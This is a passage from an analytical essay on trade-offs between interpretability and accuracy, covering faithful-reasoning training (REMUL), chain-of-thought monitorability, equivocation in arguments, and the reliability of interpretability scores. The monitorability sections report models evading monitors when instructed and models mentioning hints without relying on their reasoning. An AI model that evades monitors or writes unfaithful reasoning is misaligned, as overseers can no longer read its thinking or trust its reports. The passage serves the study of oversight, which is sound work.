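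They trained two models with about 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other sets of problems. The table gives averages over the four sets. "Hints" is the share of changed answers for which the model credited the hint.

| Training | Qwen3: accuracy (%) | Qwen3: hints (%) | Phi-4: accuracy (%) | Phi-4: hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 65.9 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
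| Faithfulness only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

Training for faithfulness alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Phi-4. When training rewarded the model for both answering correctly and matching listeners, the two goals interfered, and Qwen3 ended up less accurate and less likely to credit hints than before training.

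REMUL trains the model to give correct answers in a separate stage, after the training with listeners. This second stage scores only the words of the final answer, not the reasoning. The two models ended up 1.8 and 1.5 points more accurate than they were at the start, and both credited hints more often, by 2.5 points each.

Whether REMUL reduces accuracy depends on the comparison. It improved both accuracy and faithfulness over the untrained models. But its accuracy was 1.0 points lower for Qwen3 and 1.6 lower for Phi-4 than with training only for correctness, the baseline Kirchner and colleagues used to measure their tax. Three of the four test sets had 250 questions or fewer, so small differences on them may be due to chance. On the fourth, which had 3,259 logic puzzles, REMUL trailed correctness-only training by 2.6 points for Qwen3 and 1.7 for Phi-4.

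A model can also improve on one measure of faithfulness while getting worse on others. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3 directly for crediting hints, the share of hints it credited rose to 78%. But its average accuracy fell by almost five points, and it did worse than the untrained model on the tests with early answers and inserted mistakes. It had learned to mention hints without relying more on its written reasoning. REMUL improved Qwen3's average score on all three measures.

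Readability also improved, although the training didn't reward it directly. With REMUL, Qwen3's average on Emmons and colleagues' ratings rose from 93.2% to 94.1% of the maximum. The model's reasoning also contained fewer phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", which often signal a change of direction.

So faithfulness, readability and accuracy can rise together, at least by a point or two. But the readability scores were already close to the maximum, and no people rated the text. The experiment also doesn't show what would have to be given up to make badly garbled reasoning readable.

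### Paying for monitorability with computation

A developer can also get a model that is easier to monitor by choosing a smaller one and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of monitorability in 24 test environments. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final answers.

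OpenAI studied the effect of model size by training a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without putting it into words. OpenAI found that a smaller model using more reasoning effort could match a larger model using less, and was easier to monitor.

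OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of this choice. Suppose a large model that reasons briefly solves 70% of a set of problems and uses one unit of computation per problem. A small model that reasons at length also solves 70% but uses three units per problem. If the large model used three units per problem, it would solve 74%. The small model therefore needs two extra units per problem for the same accuracy, or is four percentage points less accurate for the same computation.

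These figures are invented. OpenAI's announcement describes the loss of capability as small but doesn't quantify it or the extra computation. It also doesn't mention the longer wait for an answer, which might matter more to users than the computation. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend, so the results are better evidence that the tradeoff exists than of its exact size.

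Another option is to use extra compute only when there is reason for suspicion. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and showed the monitor the new reasoning they produced in response. This generally improved monitoring, particularly for models that had initially reasoned only briefly. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less.

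Keeping reasoning monitorable may require giving up more as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests that instructed it to evade monitors. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the documentation for a later version, quotes OpenAI as saying that this version was even better at evasion in some tests.

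*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a possible explanation. Better pretraining and some design changes help models solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect signs of lower monitorability. But if the most capable models need to write less, a developer who wants a given level of monitorability may have to give up more capability to get it.

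Further training might recover some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for chains of thought that carry information about its output, without a monitor or labelled examples. Monitoring improved for three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it. If the method also preserves accuracy in large models, monitorability could require extra resources only during training, instead of every time the model runs.

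The table sets out the measured costs. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Property | Study | Measure | Kind of cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability, one model | Kirchner and colleagues | Small verifier; people with 45 seconds per solution | Accuracy, compared with correctness-only training | About 20 |
| Checkability, one model | Kim and Lee | Small verifier | Accuracy, compared with the solver | 34.7 |
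| Checkability, separate translator | Kim and Lee | Small verifier | Accuracy, compared with the solver | 0.1 |
| | | | Computation for a second text | Not measured |
| Faithfulness, trained for alone | REMUL | Hints, early answers, inserted mistakes | Accuracy, compared with no further training | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| Faithfulness, with separate training for correctness | REMUL | The same | Accuracy, compared with no further training | None (a gain of 1.5 to 1.8) |
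| | | | Accuracy, compared with correctness-only training | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Readability, as a by-product of REMUL | REMUL | Rating by a language model | No separate cost | Not applicable |
| Monitorability | OpenAI | 13 evaluations with a monitor | Computation at similar capability | No figure |
| | | | Capability at equal computation | "Small" |

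## How trade-off arguments change definition between premise and conclusion

Each of these costs applies to one property, measured in one way. People who argue about interpretability often start with a result about one property and end with a claim about another, because they call both "interpretability". Logicians call this equivocation. The two simplified arguments below, one from each side of the dispute, both fail this way.

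### "Oversight costs no accuracy"

1. For some task, a decomposable model is as accurate as the best opaque model.
2. Decomposable models are interpretable.
3. People can oversee interpretable models.
4. Therefore, for that task, oversight costs no accuracy.

"Interpretable" changes meaning between premises 2 and 3. In premise 2, it means that each part of the model has a meaning, but in premise 3 it has to mean that a person can notice when the model goes wrong, since oversight requires that. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict hospital readmissions meets only the first definition. It matched boosted trees in accuracy, and a doctor can read any one of its 4,456 terms, but nobody could read enough of them to check a prediction.

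Koike (2026), in *BAM*, makes a similar complaint about GA²Ms, the additive models with terms for pairs of features. Researchers regard them as "glass-box" models because every term can be plotted. According to Koike, the plots are often so irregular that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against knowledge of the subject. Koike therefore restricted each pair's term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six data sets, the restricted models were about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA²Ms. Meeting the stricter definition of "interpretable" reduced accuracy on these data sets, though apparently only slightly.

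We can make the oversight argument valid by writing "decomposable" in both premises. It then depends on the claim that people can oversee decomposable models, which needs separate evidence. By definition, decomposability means only that people can inspect each part and find a meaning in it. That premise supports only the much weaker conclusion that, for that task, being able to inspect each part does not reduce accuracy. A hospital would still not know whether its doctors would catch the model's mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see every weight of a small linear model were no better at correcting its errors than people who could not, and were sometimes worse.

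### "Any understanding costs accuracy"

1. For some task, every model small enough to work through by hand is less accurate than the best model.
2. A model is interpretable only if a person can work through it by hand.
3. People can understand something about a model only if it is interpretable.
4. Therefore, for that task, any understanding costs accuracy.

In premise 2, "interpretable" means simulatable. Premise 3 is plausible only if the word means that people can understand the model in some respect, which is a much easier condition to meet. For example, a regulator can use exact SHAP values to show that a black box uses postcodes. The regulator then understands something about the model, although nobody could work through it by hand and its accuracy hasn't been reduced.

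If "interpretable" means "simulatable" throughout, premise 3 is false. Without premise 3, it follows only that a model a person can work through by hand is less accurate for that task, which repeats premise 1.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) describe similar reasoning about medical AI. The premises are that highly accurate systems have low explainability and that people can't assess whether a system with low explainability is trustworthy. The conclusion is that nobody can assess whether a highly accurate system is trustworthy. Erasmus et al. find this odd, because accuracy should count in a system's favour.

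Erasmus and colleagues trace the confusion to people who treat "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. They argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. For example, we can explain why a steel bearing moves across a table by citing the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. If we replace the law with several more detailed laws that together imply it, the explanation becomes harder to follow, but we can still deduce the movement from it. They conclude that accuracy does not trade off against explainability, and that any trade-off is with understanding.

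By this standard, a complete list of a network's calculations could explain its output even if nobody could read the list. Erasmus and colleagues state openly that they use "explanation" in this sense. But someone who told a doctor that accuracy doesn't trade off against explainability, without giving this definition, would mislead the doctor in the same way that the oversight argument misleads its readers.

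### From one accurate model to "no trade-off"

Some arguments go wrong even when "interpretable" keeps its meaning. A common mistake is to conclude that there is no trade-off because an accurate interpretable model exists for one task. Dziugaite and colleagues write that the work of Semenova and colleagues on simple, accurate models can be viewed as "evidence that refutes the interpretability-versus-performance trade-off". Finding such a model for one problem shows that interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it could still do so for most problems, or for the next one a lender faces.

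Dziugaite and colleagues do not make this mistake, but the quotation omits their qualifications. Their next sentence limits the result to cases where a restriction raises approximation error much less than it lowers estimation error, and elsewhere in the paper they show how accuracy can fall.

Whether a trade-off exists depends on the task. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but lose performance when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many features. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are up. A GAM adds up terms for single switches, and a GA²M also includes terms for pairs, but neither can predict all eight combinations correctly. A decision tree with eight leaves can predict them all.

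An argument can also move from "almost as accurate" to "no trade-off". *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a study in which David Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose predictive power means improvement over guessing, guessing is wrong half the time, and the best model is wrong 5% of the time. A simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong 9.5% of the time, almost twice as often as the best model. According to the paper, Hand concluded that simple models should often be preferred for their "inherent interpretability", but the comparison it describes is between simplicity and accuracy. The paper also advises researchers to measure how models of different complexity perform, which would show the size of any loss.

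The difference between whether an interpretable model exists and whether anyone has found it would matter in law. Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A company could search half-heartedly, find nothing and keep selling its black box until someone else found such a model. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That rule would require a measurement instead of a claim about what exists. Both rules would still need to define "interpretable", or companies could choose whichever definition suited their products.

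### From one model to its whole class

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes. She describes her team's entry as an additive model, "a known form of interpretable model".

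The phrase is shorthand, and Rudin states in the same paper that there can never be a single definition of interpretability. But a reader could take the phrase to mean that every additive model is interpretable because the winning one was, including the additive model with 4,456 terms.

A researcher who treats a whole class of models as interpretable can take evidence of accuracy from a complex member and evidence of interpretability from a simple one. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMs as models whose predictions are transparent because each is broken into a sum. It then proposes a more complex additive model, with higher-order terms and several levels of resolution. The new model ranked in the top third in a large benchmark for tabular data, which included 29 methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. This ranking is evidence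 that the model is accurate, but showing that a person can follow it would take a separate test, because its extra terms may make it harder to read than an ordinary GAM.

People make the opposite mistake when they call a particular network opaque because networks usually are, even if it is small enough to work through with a calculator.

### From accuracy to other costs

"Cost" can change meaning as well. A restriction may leave accuracy unchanged but require more computation or more work from people. Rudin acknowledges that "interpretable models can entail significant effort to construct". Experts have to decide what interpretability means for the problem and build suitable features, and the computer then has to solve a harder optimization problem. She adds that many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models.

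She rightly presents her view that a flawed model would cost more in high-stakes decisions as a judgment about the relative importance of two costs. Citing her claim about accuracy as proof that interpretability costs nothing would be a mistake, because a company with a small budget might accept that an equally accurate interpretable model exists and still be unable to afford the search for it.

Other results can be misread in the same way. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models need far more computation to match dense ones. Kim and Lee's rewriting of solutions barely changed accuracy, but it needs a second model.

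Post-hoc explanations leave a model's accuracy unchanged, but Lipton warns that they can mislead. He compares them to the reasons given for hiring and college admissions decisions, where appeals to qualities like "leadership" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An explanation can therefore harm someone who relies on it even if it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

### Whether the definitions agree closely enough

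One defence of loose usage is that a model meeting one definition usually meets the others, so switching between them does little harm. This is often true of very small models. The three-rule list for predicting re-arrest is sparse (it has few parts), decomposable (each part has a meaning) and simulatable (anyone can work through it), so an argument about it could switch between these definitions without going wrong.

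However, a larger model can meet one definition and fail another. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a search for models that predict high-ozone days from 72 features, such as the temperature at different times of day. The search balanced predictive performance against the number of features a model uses, the number of interactions it has, and the number of non-monotone features, meaning those where raising the value sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. The table shows the best AUC (0.5 is random guessing) among ten of the resulting models under different rules for what counts as interpretable.

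| Models that count as interpretable | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.878 |
| No interactions | 0.878 |
| No non-monotone features | 0.874 |
| At most three features | 0.841 |
| All three restrictions | 0.802 |

With the same data and the same ten models, the cost of interpretability is zero under one rule and 0.037 under another. Combining the three rules raises the cost to 0.076. These results come from only one data set, and a difference as small as 0.004 could be due to chance.

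Even if the three counts correlate strongly across all possible models, that would not help a developer much, because the search is designed to discard any model that another beats on every measure. Among the models that remain, improving one measure generally means doing worse on another. The definitions therefore disagree most among the models a developer would consider.

### Staying neutral between definitions

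Dziugaite and colleagues leave "interpretable" undefined on purpose. They avoid equivocation as long as they keep the set of interpretable models the same throughout the argument.

Because the theory is neutral among definitions, it cannot be used to determine how much performance would be lost under a particular one. To defend either of the two numbered arguments with the theory, one must choose a set of models and measure the performance lost by restricting the choice to that set, and the result applies only to that set.

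### Letting the purpose choose the definition

Another defence is that people seldom want interpretability for its own sake. Fazelpour describes it as a means to ends such as safety, better decisions or public accountability. If so, the purpose should determine which definition to use.

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) argues that the right method for explaining an opaque model depends on what needs explaining, to whom and why. A refused borrower might need to hear that the lender would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The lender can tell her this without changing the model, because the explanation doesn't describe the model's internal workings. A regulator who wants to read every rule the lender applies needs a model with readable rules, which may be less accurate. What the lender must give up for interpretability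 therefore depends on who needs the explanation and why.

The purpose can fit more than one definition. Buchholz accepts that several methods can serve the same end. A hospital that wants to find dangerous patterns before using a model could require a GAM and read its curves, or keep a neural network and alter one feature at a time to see how the predictions change. Both methods might reveal the asthma pattern, but only requiring a GAM restricts the choice of model.

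One setting can also involve several purposes. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models matters insofar as it threatens how well a model works on new patients or how well clinicians and machines make decisions together. Readable curves might help researchers judge whether a pattern will hold in another hospital. A doctor with a few minutes per patient might benefit more from a warning that a case is unusual, which helped some participants in the apartment-price experiments.

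A model may also meet a definition of interpretability without serving the definition's purpose. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had made them, although the tree's simplicity was supposed to encourage trust. If trust was the only goal, any accuracy lost by choosing the tree brought no benefit. Fazelpour also reports Alex John London's suggestion that testing a medical model's accuracy on diverse data sets might improve safety more than making the model interpretable.

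Fazelpour's most important addition is that model accuracy and decision accuracy can differ. Suppose an interpretable model is right 90% of the time and doctors catch half its errors, while a black box is right 93% of the time and doctors catch a tenth of its errors. If the doctors never overrule a correct prediction, their decisions are right 95% of the time with the interpretable model and 93.7% with the black box. Choosing the interpretable model therefore lowers model accuracy by three points but raises decision accuracy by 1.3 points.

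These figures are invented, and the gain depends on doctors catching more errors when they can understand the model. The apartment-price experiments give reason to doubt that they always will. Even so, the example shows that "accuracy" can change meaning during an argument, just as "interpretable" can. Someone who says that interpretability reduces accuracy may mean the model's accuracy, while someone who says that it improves accuracy may mean the doctors'.

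### Doing without the word

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a requirement for AI at all. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she argues that the concept is neither intuitively clear nor easy to implement, and that people mostly value it as a means to goals such as fairness or privacy. She recommends working on those goals directly, with whatever tools serve them.

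The two numbered arguments offer some support for her view. Once we repair them, neither contains the word "interpretable", and neither loses anything of value without it. One is about being able to inspect each part of a model, and the other is about being able to work through the model by hand.

According to Erasmus and colleagues, Krishnan argues that the search for definitions is misguided because it reduces every solution to making networks more transparent. They find her case for other solutions compelling but say it is no reason to stop defining interpretability, especially while people confuse the term with related ideas. Their reply is fair, because a hospital that pursues safety directly still has to choose between readable curves, warnings and further tests, and it needs precise names for the properties it is comparing.

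It can also be hard to work on a goal directly. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when the score that training optimizes does not match their goal in use, often because they can't express that goal as a number. For example, measuring accuracy on the hospital records could not have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models. The doctors needed a model whose parts they could read and question one at a time, and they could have asked for that without using the word "interpretable".

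## When results from different studies can be compared

Suppose a lender has trained five models on its loan records and wants to know whether the interpretable ones are less accurate:

- a ridge regression on 10,000 features, all of them unnamed outputs of other software
- a decision tree of depth four, grown by CART, with 15 questions about familiar facts such as income
- a GAM with 60 smooth curves, one per familiar feature, trained with a fixed penalty that guarantees one best solution
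- a neural network with four inputs, two hidden units and one output, which makes ten weights
- a kernel machine that compares each applicant with 5,000 past borrowers, using similarity scores with no intuitive meaning and a training formula that gives one best solution

The lender also has to choose cut-offs. It calls a model simulatable if a clerk can work out one prediction within five minutes, at ten seconds a step. It calls a model sparse if it has at most 100 parts, whether these are weights, questions, curves or stored borrowers. The accuracies in the table are invented.

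| Model | Simulatable | Sparse | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | no (28 hours) | no (10,000) | no | yes | 90 |
| Tree | yes (40 seconds) | yes (15) | yes | no | 84 |
| GAM | no (10 minutes) | yes (60) | yes | yes | 91 |
| Neural network | yes (2 minutes) | yes (10) | no | no | 86 |
| Kernel machine | no (over 13 hours) | no (5,000) | no | yes | 93 |

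These answers don't produce a single ranking of the models. The tree and the GAM each pass three tests, but each fails one that the other passes. The ridge regression and the kernel machine pass only the test about training. The network fails that test but is small enough to work through by hand.

The apparent trade-off also depends on the definition of interpretability. For each definition, the next table compares the most accurate model that meets it with the most accurate one that doesn't.

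| Definition | Best model that meets it (%) | Best model that does not (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 86 (network) | 93 (kernel machine) | −7 |
| Sparsity | 91 (GAM) | 93 (kernel machine) | −2 |
| Decomposability | 91 (GAM) | 93 (kernel machine) | −2 |
| Algorithmic transparency | 93 (kernel machine) | 86 (network) | +7 |

A researcher who defines interpretability as simulatability would report that interpretable models are seven points less accurate, while one who defines it as algorithmic transparency would report that they are seven points more accurate. Requiring algorithmic transparency doesn't reduce accuracy here, but it doesn't improve it either, since the lender could have chosen the kernel machine without the requirement.

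The measured cost also depends on the cut-off. If the clerk had 15 minutes instead of five, the GAM would count as simulatable, and the cost of simulatability would fall from seven points to two. The GAM would then pass all four tests, although the tree would still be much quicker to work through.

### What pooling requires

Suppose one study finds that limiting trees to seven leaves costs six points of accuracy, and another finds that requiring high user ratings costs nothing. The average, three points, is not the cost of anything. Before researchers average two results, or treat one as confirming the other, the studies should match in five respects:

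- Property: Kruschel and colleagues judged GAMs by their plots, while Bell and colleagues asked people to anticipate outputs, so their findings of no trade-off concern different things.
- Measure: researchers can measure sparsity in leaves or in rules, and circuit size in edges or in nodes, and the choice can change which model looks simpler.
- Audience: GPT-4o, a medical student and a loan clerk may not be able to follow the same model.
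- Baseline: REMUL, the method for training faithful reasoning, raised accuracy compared with the untrained model but lowered it compared with training only for correct answers.
- Kind of cost: nobody can average a loss of accuracy with extra training time, and a loss of AUC is not a loss of accuracy.

Two older summaries of the trade-off, both of which suggest that it is small, show how hard it is to meet these conditions.

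### The 16 drug-research tasks

Johansson and colleagues (2011) compared transparent methods (such as decision trees and decision lists) with ensembles, which combine many models. According to Garouani and colleagues, random forests were the most accurate ensembles, and Chipper, which builds decision lists, slightly outperformed the other transparent methods. Across 16 classification tasks, the gap between random forests and Chipper averaged less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC.

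This comparison defines interpretability by the form of the model, so a method counts as transparent if it produces trees or lists, however long they are. Members of the same group had already pointed out this definition's weakness. Sönströd, Johansson and colleagues (2008) found that algorithms designed only for accuracy could produce decision lists that were very hard to interpret, so they measured comprehensibility partly by size. Löfström and Johansson likewise doubted that anyone could comprehend an extremely bushy tree.

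Garouani and colleagues describe Chipper's models as relatively simple, but that description does not specify a cut-off. Someone who accepts only lists of five rules would have to repeat the comparison with that limit and might find a larger gap.

The two limits on the gap are also not equally reassuring. Losing five percentage points of accuracy doubles the errors of a forest that is right 95% of the time, but adds only a sixth to those of one that is right 70% of the time. An AUC gap of almost 0.1 would be large, since the useful range runs only from 0.5 to 1. On the pneumonia data, Caruana's GA²M and logistic regression differed in AUC by about 0.014.

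### Hand's 90 per cent

The claim that simple models achieve more than 90% of the possible predictive power comes from Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. He took ten randomly selected data sets and looked up the error of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes using weighted sums of the features. He compared it with the lowest error he could find in the literature for any method. If m₀ is the error from always predicting the most common class, m_L the linear method's error and m_T the best method's error, then

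share of the achievable improvement = (m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T).

The share was about 85% or more on all ten data sets and above 90% on seven. The table shows four of the data sets, and its last column is calculated from Hand's error rates.

| Data set | Most common class: error (%) | Linear method: error (%) | Best method: error (%) | Share of improvement (%) | Linear errors per error of the best method |
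|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 89 | 1.9 |
| Pima | 35.0 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 85 | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 100 | 1.0 |

By Hand's measure, the linear method did better on the segmentation data than on the Pima data. Yet it made almost six times as many errors as the best method on the segmentation data, and only about 12% more on the Pima data. A colleague pointed out this problem to Hand, who acknowledged it and replied that when both error rates are low, the difference affects few cases and may disappear once conditions change.

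That reply rests on Hand's main argument, which is about using models in practice rather than understanding them. The people a lender assesses next year may differ from those in its records, and the lender may redefine "default" or misjudge how much each kind of mistake costs. Hand thought these uncertainties could easily outweigh a small advantage measured on a fixed data set.

He also explained why simple models capture so much. Suppose every feature has a correlation of τ with the outcome and ρ with every other feature. His formula for the variation that d features leave unexplained implies that they explain a share of

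dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ).

If both correlations are 0.5, the first feature explains 25% of the variation, the second adds 8.3 percentage points, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.5. Later features add less because they largely repeat information in the earlier ones.

Other statisticians published replies to Hand. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, argued that diminishing gains do not mean a lack of important progress, because "low-lying fruit is often easier to gather". Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, offered more evidence for simple rules. But he also described a way to compare classifiers without knowing how serious each kind of mistake is, which he considered an important exception to Hand's argument. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that the ratio of error rates might be a sensible measure for a program that reads zip codes, where he imagined conditions would change little.

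Hand's comparison did not rely on a definition of interpretability. He mostly used "simple" to mean an early method with an uncomplicated form, here a linear one. He also cited a rule that uses a single feature and was typically about three percentage points less accurate than a more sophisticated tree algorithm. That rule is sparse, whereas linear discriminant analysis normally gives weight to every feature. He mentioned interpretability only at the end, as a separate reason to prefer simple models, and added that users disagree about what is simple. Some favour weighted sums, others small trees, and others methods that look up similar past cases.

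The linear method's error on Hand's ten data sets was on average 2.9 percentage points higher than the best method's. This figure and the figure of less than 5% from drug research don't show that interpretability adds three to five points of error, because the two comparisons used different models and baselines. Hand's figure compares linear formulas of any length with the best of many researchers' published results on each data set. The drug-research figure compares decision lists with one type of ensemble. Neither figure takes into account whether anyone could follow the models.

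Hand gave further reasons to distrust averages of this kind. Researchers get better results from methods they know well, and the inventor of a method may favour it. A network with one hidden unit and a network with hundreds are both called neural networks. No collection of data sets is a representative sample of real problems, so an average over the collection may not apply to a particular user's problem.

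### Scores that depend on how researchers calculate them

Two studies can share a definition and still be hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features. The property studied was decomposability, which here means that someone can state the meaning of each feature.

Researchers usually automate this test. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and another scores the explanation. The study compared four scores:

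- Simulation: the scorer predicts from the explanation how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- Detection: the scorer separates passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- Purity: the scorer's labels show whether strong activations occur only with the described concept.

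The researchers used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They varied one choice at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. Google's Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

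ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

If the variance between features is 3 and the variance between repeated scores of the same feature is 1, the ICC is 0.75. Values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. The table shows the results for Pythia.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
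| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

When only the random draw changed, two simulation scores of the same feature agreed no better than scores of different features. For every measure except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than roughly chance would predict. Rewording the explanations did little harm to simulation or detection scores, but fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change.

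The sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%. Design accounted for its largest share, 11%, in detection scores on Apertus, where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%. The researchers conclude that published scores may differ because teams calculated them differently, rather than because one autoencoder is better than another.

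That conclusion needs some care because the low ICCs describe individual features, while comparisons of two autoencoders usually average over many. Random variation from the draw would largely cancel out in the average if it were independent from one feature to the next. Changing the text is a bigger problem for averages. Pythia's mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four text collections, so a difference of that size between two papers that used different text would be weak evidence that their autoencoders differ.

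The choice of score can change the size of a measured difference even when everything else is fixed. On Pythia, Matryoshka and standard autoencoders differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores but by only 0.01 in fuzzing scores.

Some variation between texts may also be real, since a feature can have a clear meaning in computer code and none in an encyclopedia. But this cannot easily explain why scores disagreed between two collections of general web text. The study covered one scorer and one layer of each language model, and it tested whether scores are reliable, not whether they measure interpretability.

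Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating an evaluation with different random draws before interpreting its scores. They recommend caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the best features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. Checking whether the explanations are worded similarly cannot replace this, because the wording stayed similar even when scores changed a lot. They also want every paper to report the text, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability.

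### Proposed standards

Researchers have long called for common standards. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers and listed 23 that called for more formal definitions or measures. They also relay the view that research on the trade-off cannot proceed without standardised metrics for the quality of explanations. That claim is too strong for a single study, since Angelino and colleagues could measure the accuracy of short rule lists without such metrics, but it is more reasonable when a researcher wants to combine studies.

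Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- Application-grounded: experts do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, or a close substitute.
- Human-grounded: people, often without expertise, do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a stand-in such as the number of rules.

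Their main rule is that the evidence should match the claim. Researchers who claim that a model helps doctors should test it with doctors, while those who claim to produce shorter rule lists can count rules, provided that earlier experiments have shown that people benefit from short lists. By this standard, Kim and Lee's result shows a loss of 0.1 points from satisfying a small verifier, but it does not yet show how much would be lost by producing solutions that people can check.

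Studies at the same level of the classification are not necessarily comparable. In the apartment-price experiments, the same participants predicted the model's output and tried to correct its mistakes. Both tasks were human-grounded, but the group that did best on one did not do best on the other.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, or typical examples. The lender's cut-off of 100 parts avoids this problem by treating a curve and a stored borrower as equal, although a borrower's record contains much more information than a single weight. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest recording how well many methods work on many real tasks, then looking for factors that explain the results. That would provide evidence, instead of intuitions, about which parts are comparable, but every entry in the record would require an experiment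 with people.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. Restricting the model can lower predictive accuracy, while explaining it after training can lower descriptive accuracy.

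The framework separates questions that other studies treat as one. When Herm and colleagues added highlighted scans to their neural network, users' ratings rose, but nobody measured descriptive accuracy. The additive model with 4,456 terms has the opposite problem, since its terms describe the model exactly but include far more than a doctor needs. The framework has no unit for relevancy, so it can show that a comparison is incomplete but cannot make two studies' results comparable. It also covers both sparsity and simulatability, so researchers still have to say which they mean.

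In the most recent proposal, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a network's internal workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A test must be able to prove the claims wrong, they must hold across repeated runs and new kinds of input, and they should help researchers anticipate failures.

One of their examples is a model that translates a sentence about a doctor into Spanish and has to choose the doctor's gender. Suppose a neuron controls the choice of the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could then represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male". Researchers can only tell which by testing the model on sentences where the two differ, such as sentences about female doctors or about men who aren't doctors.

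The bracket circuit from Gao and colleagues meets much of this standard, because the researchers used it to predict that the model would fail on long lists. Autoencoder features do not meet it if their ranking changes with which passages are sampled. The three requirements determine whether a result is fit to be compared at all, but two results that meet them may still concern different properties and so not be comparable with each other.

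### What a claim about the trade-off must state

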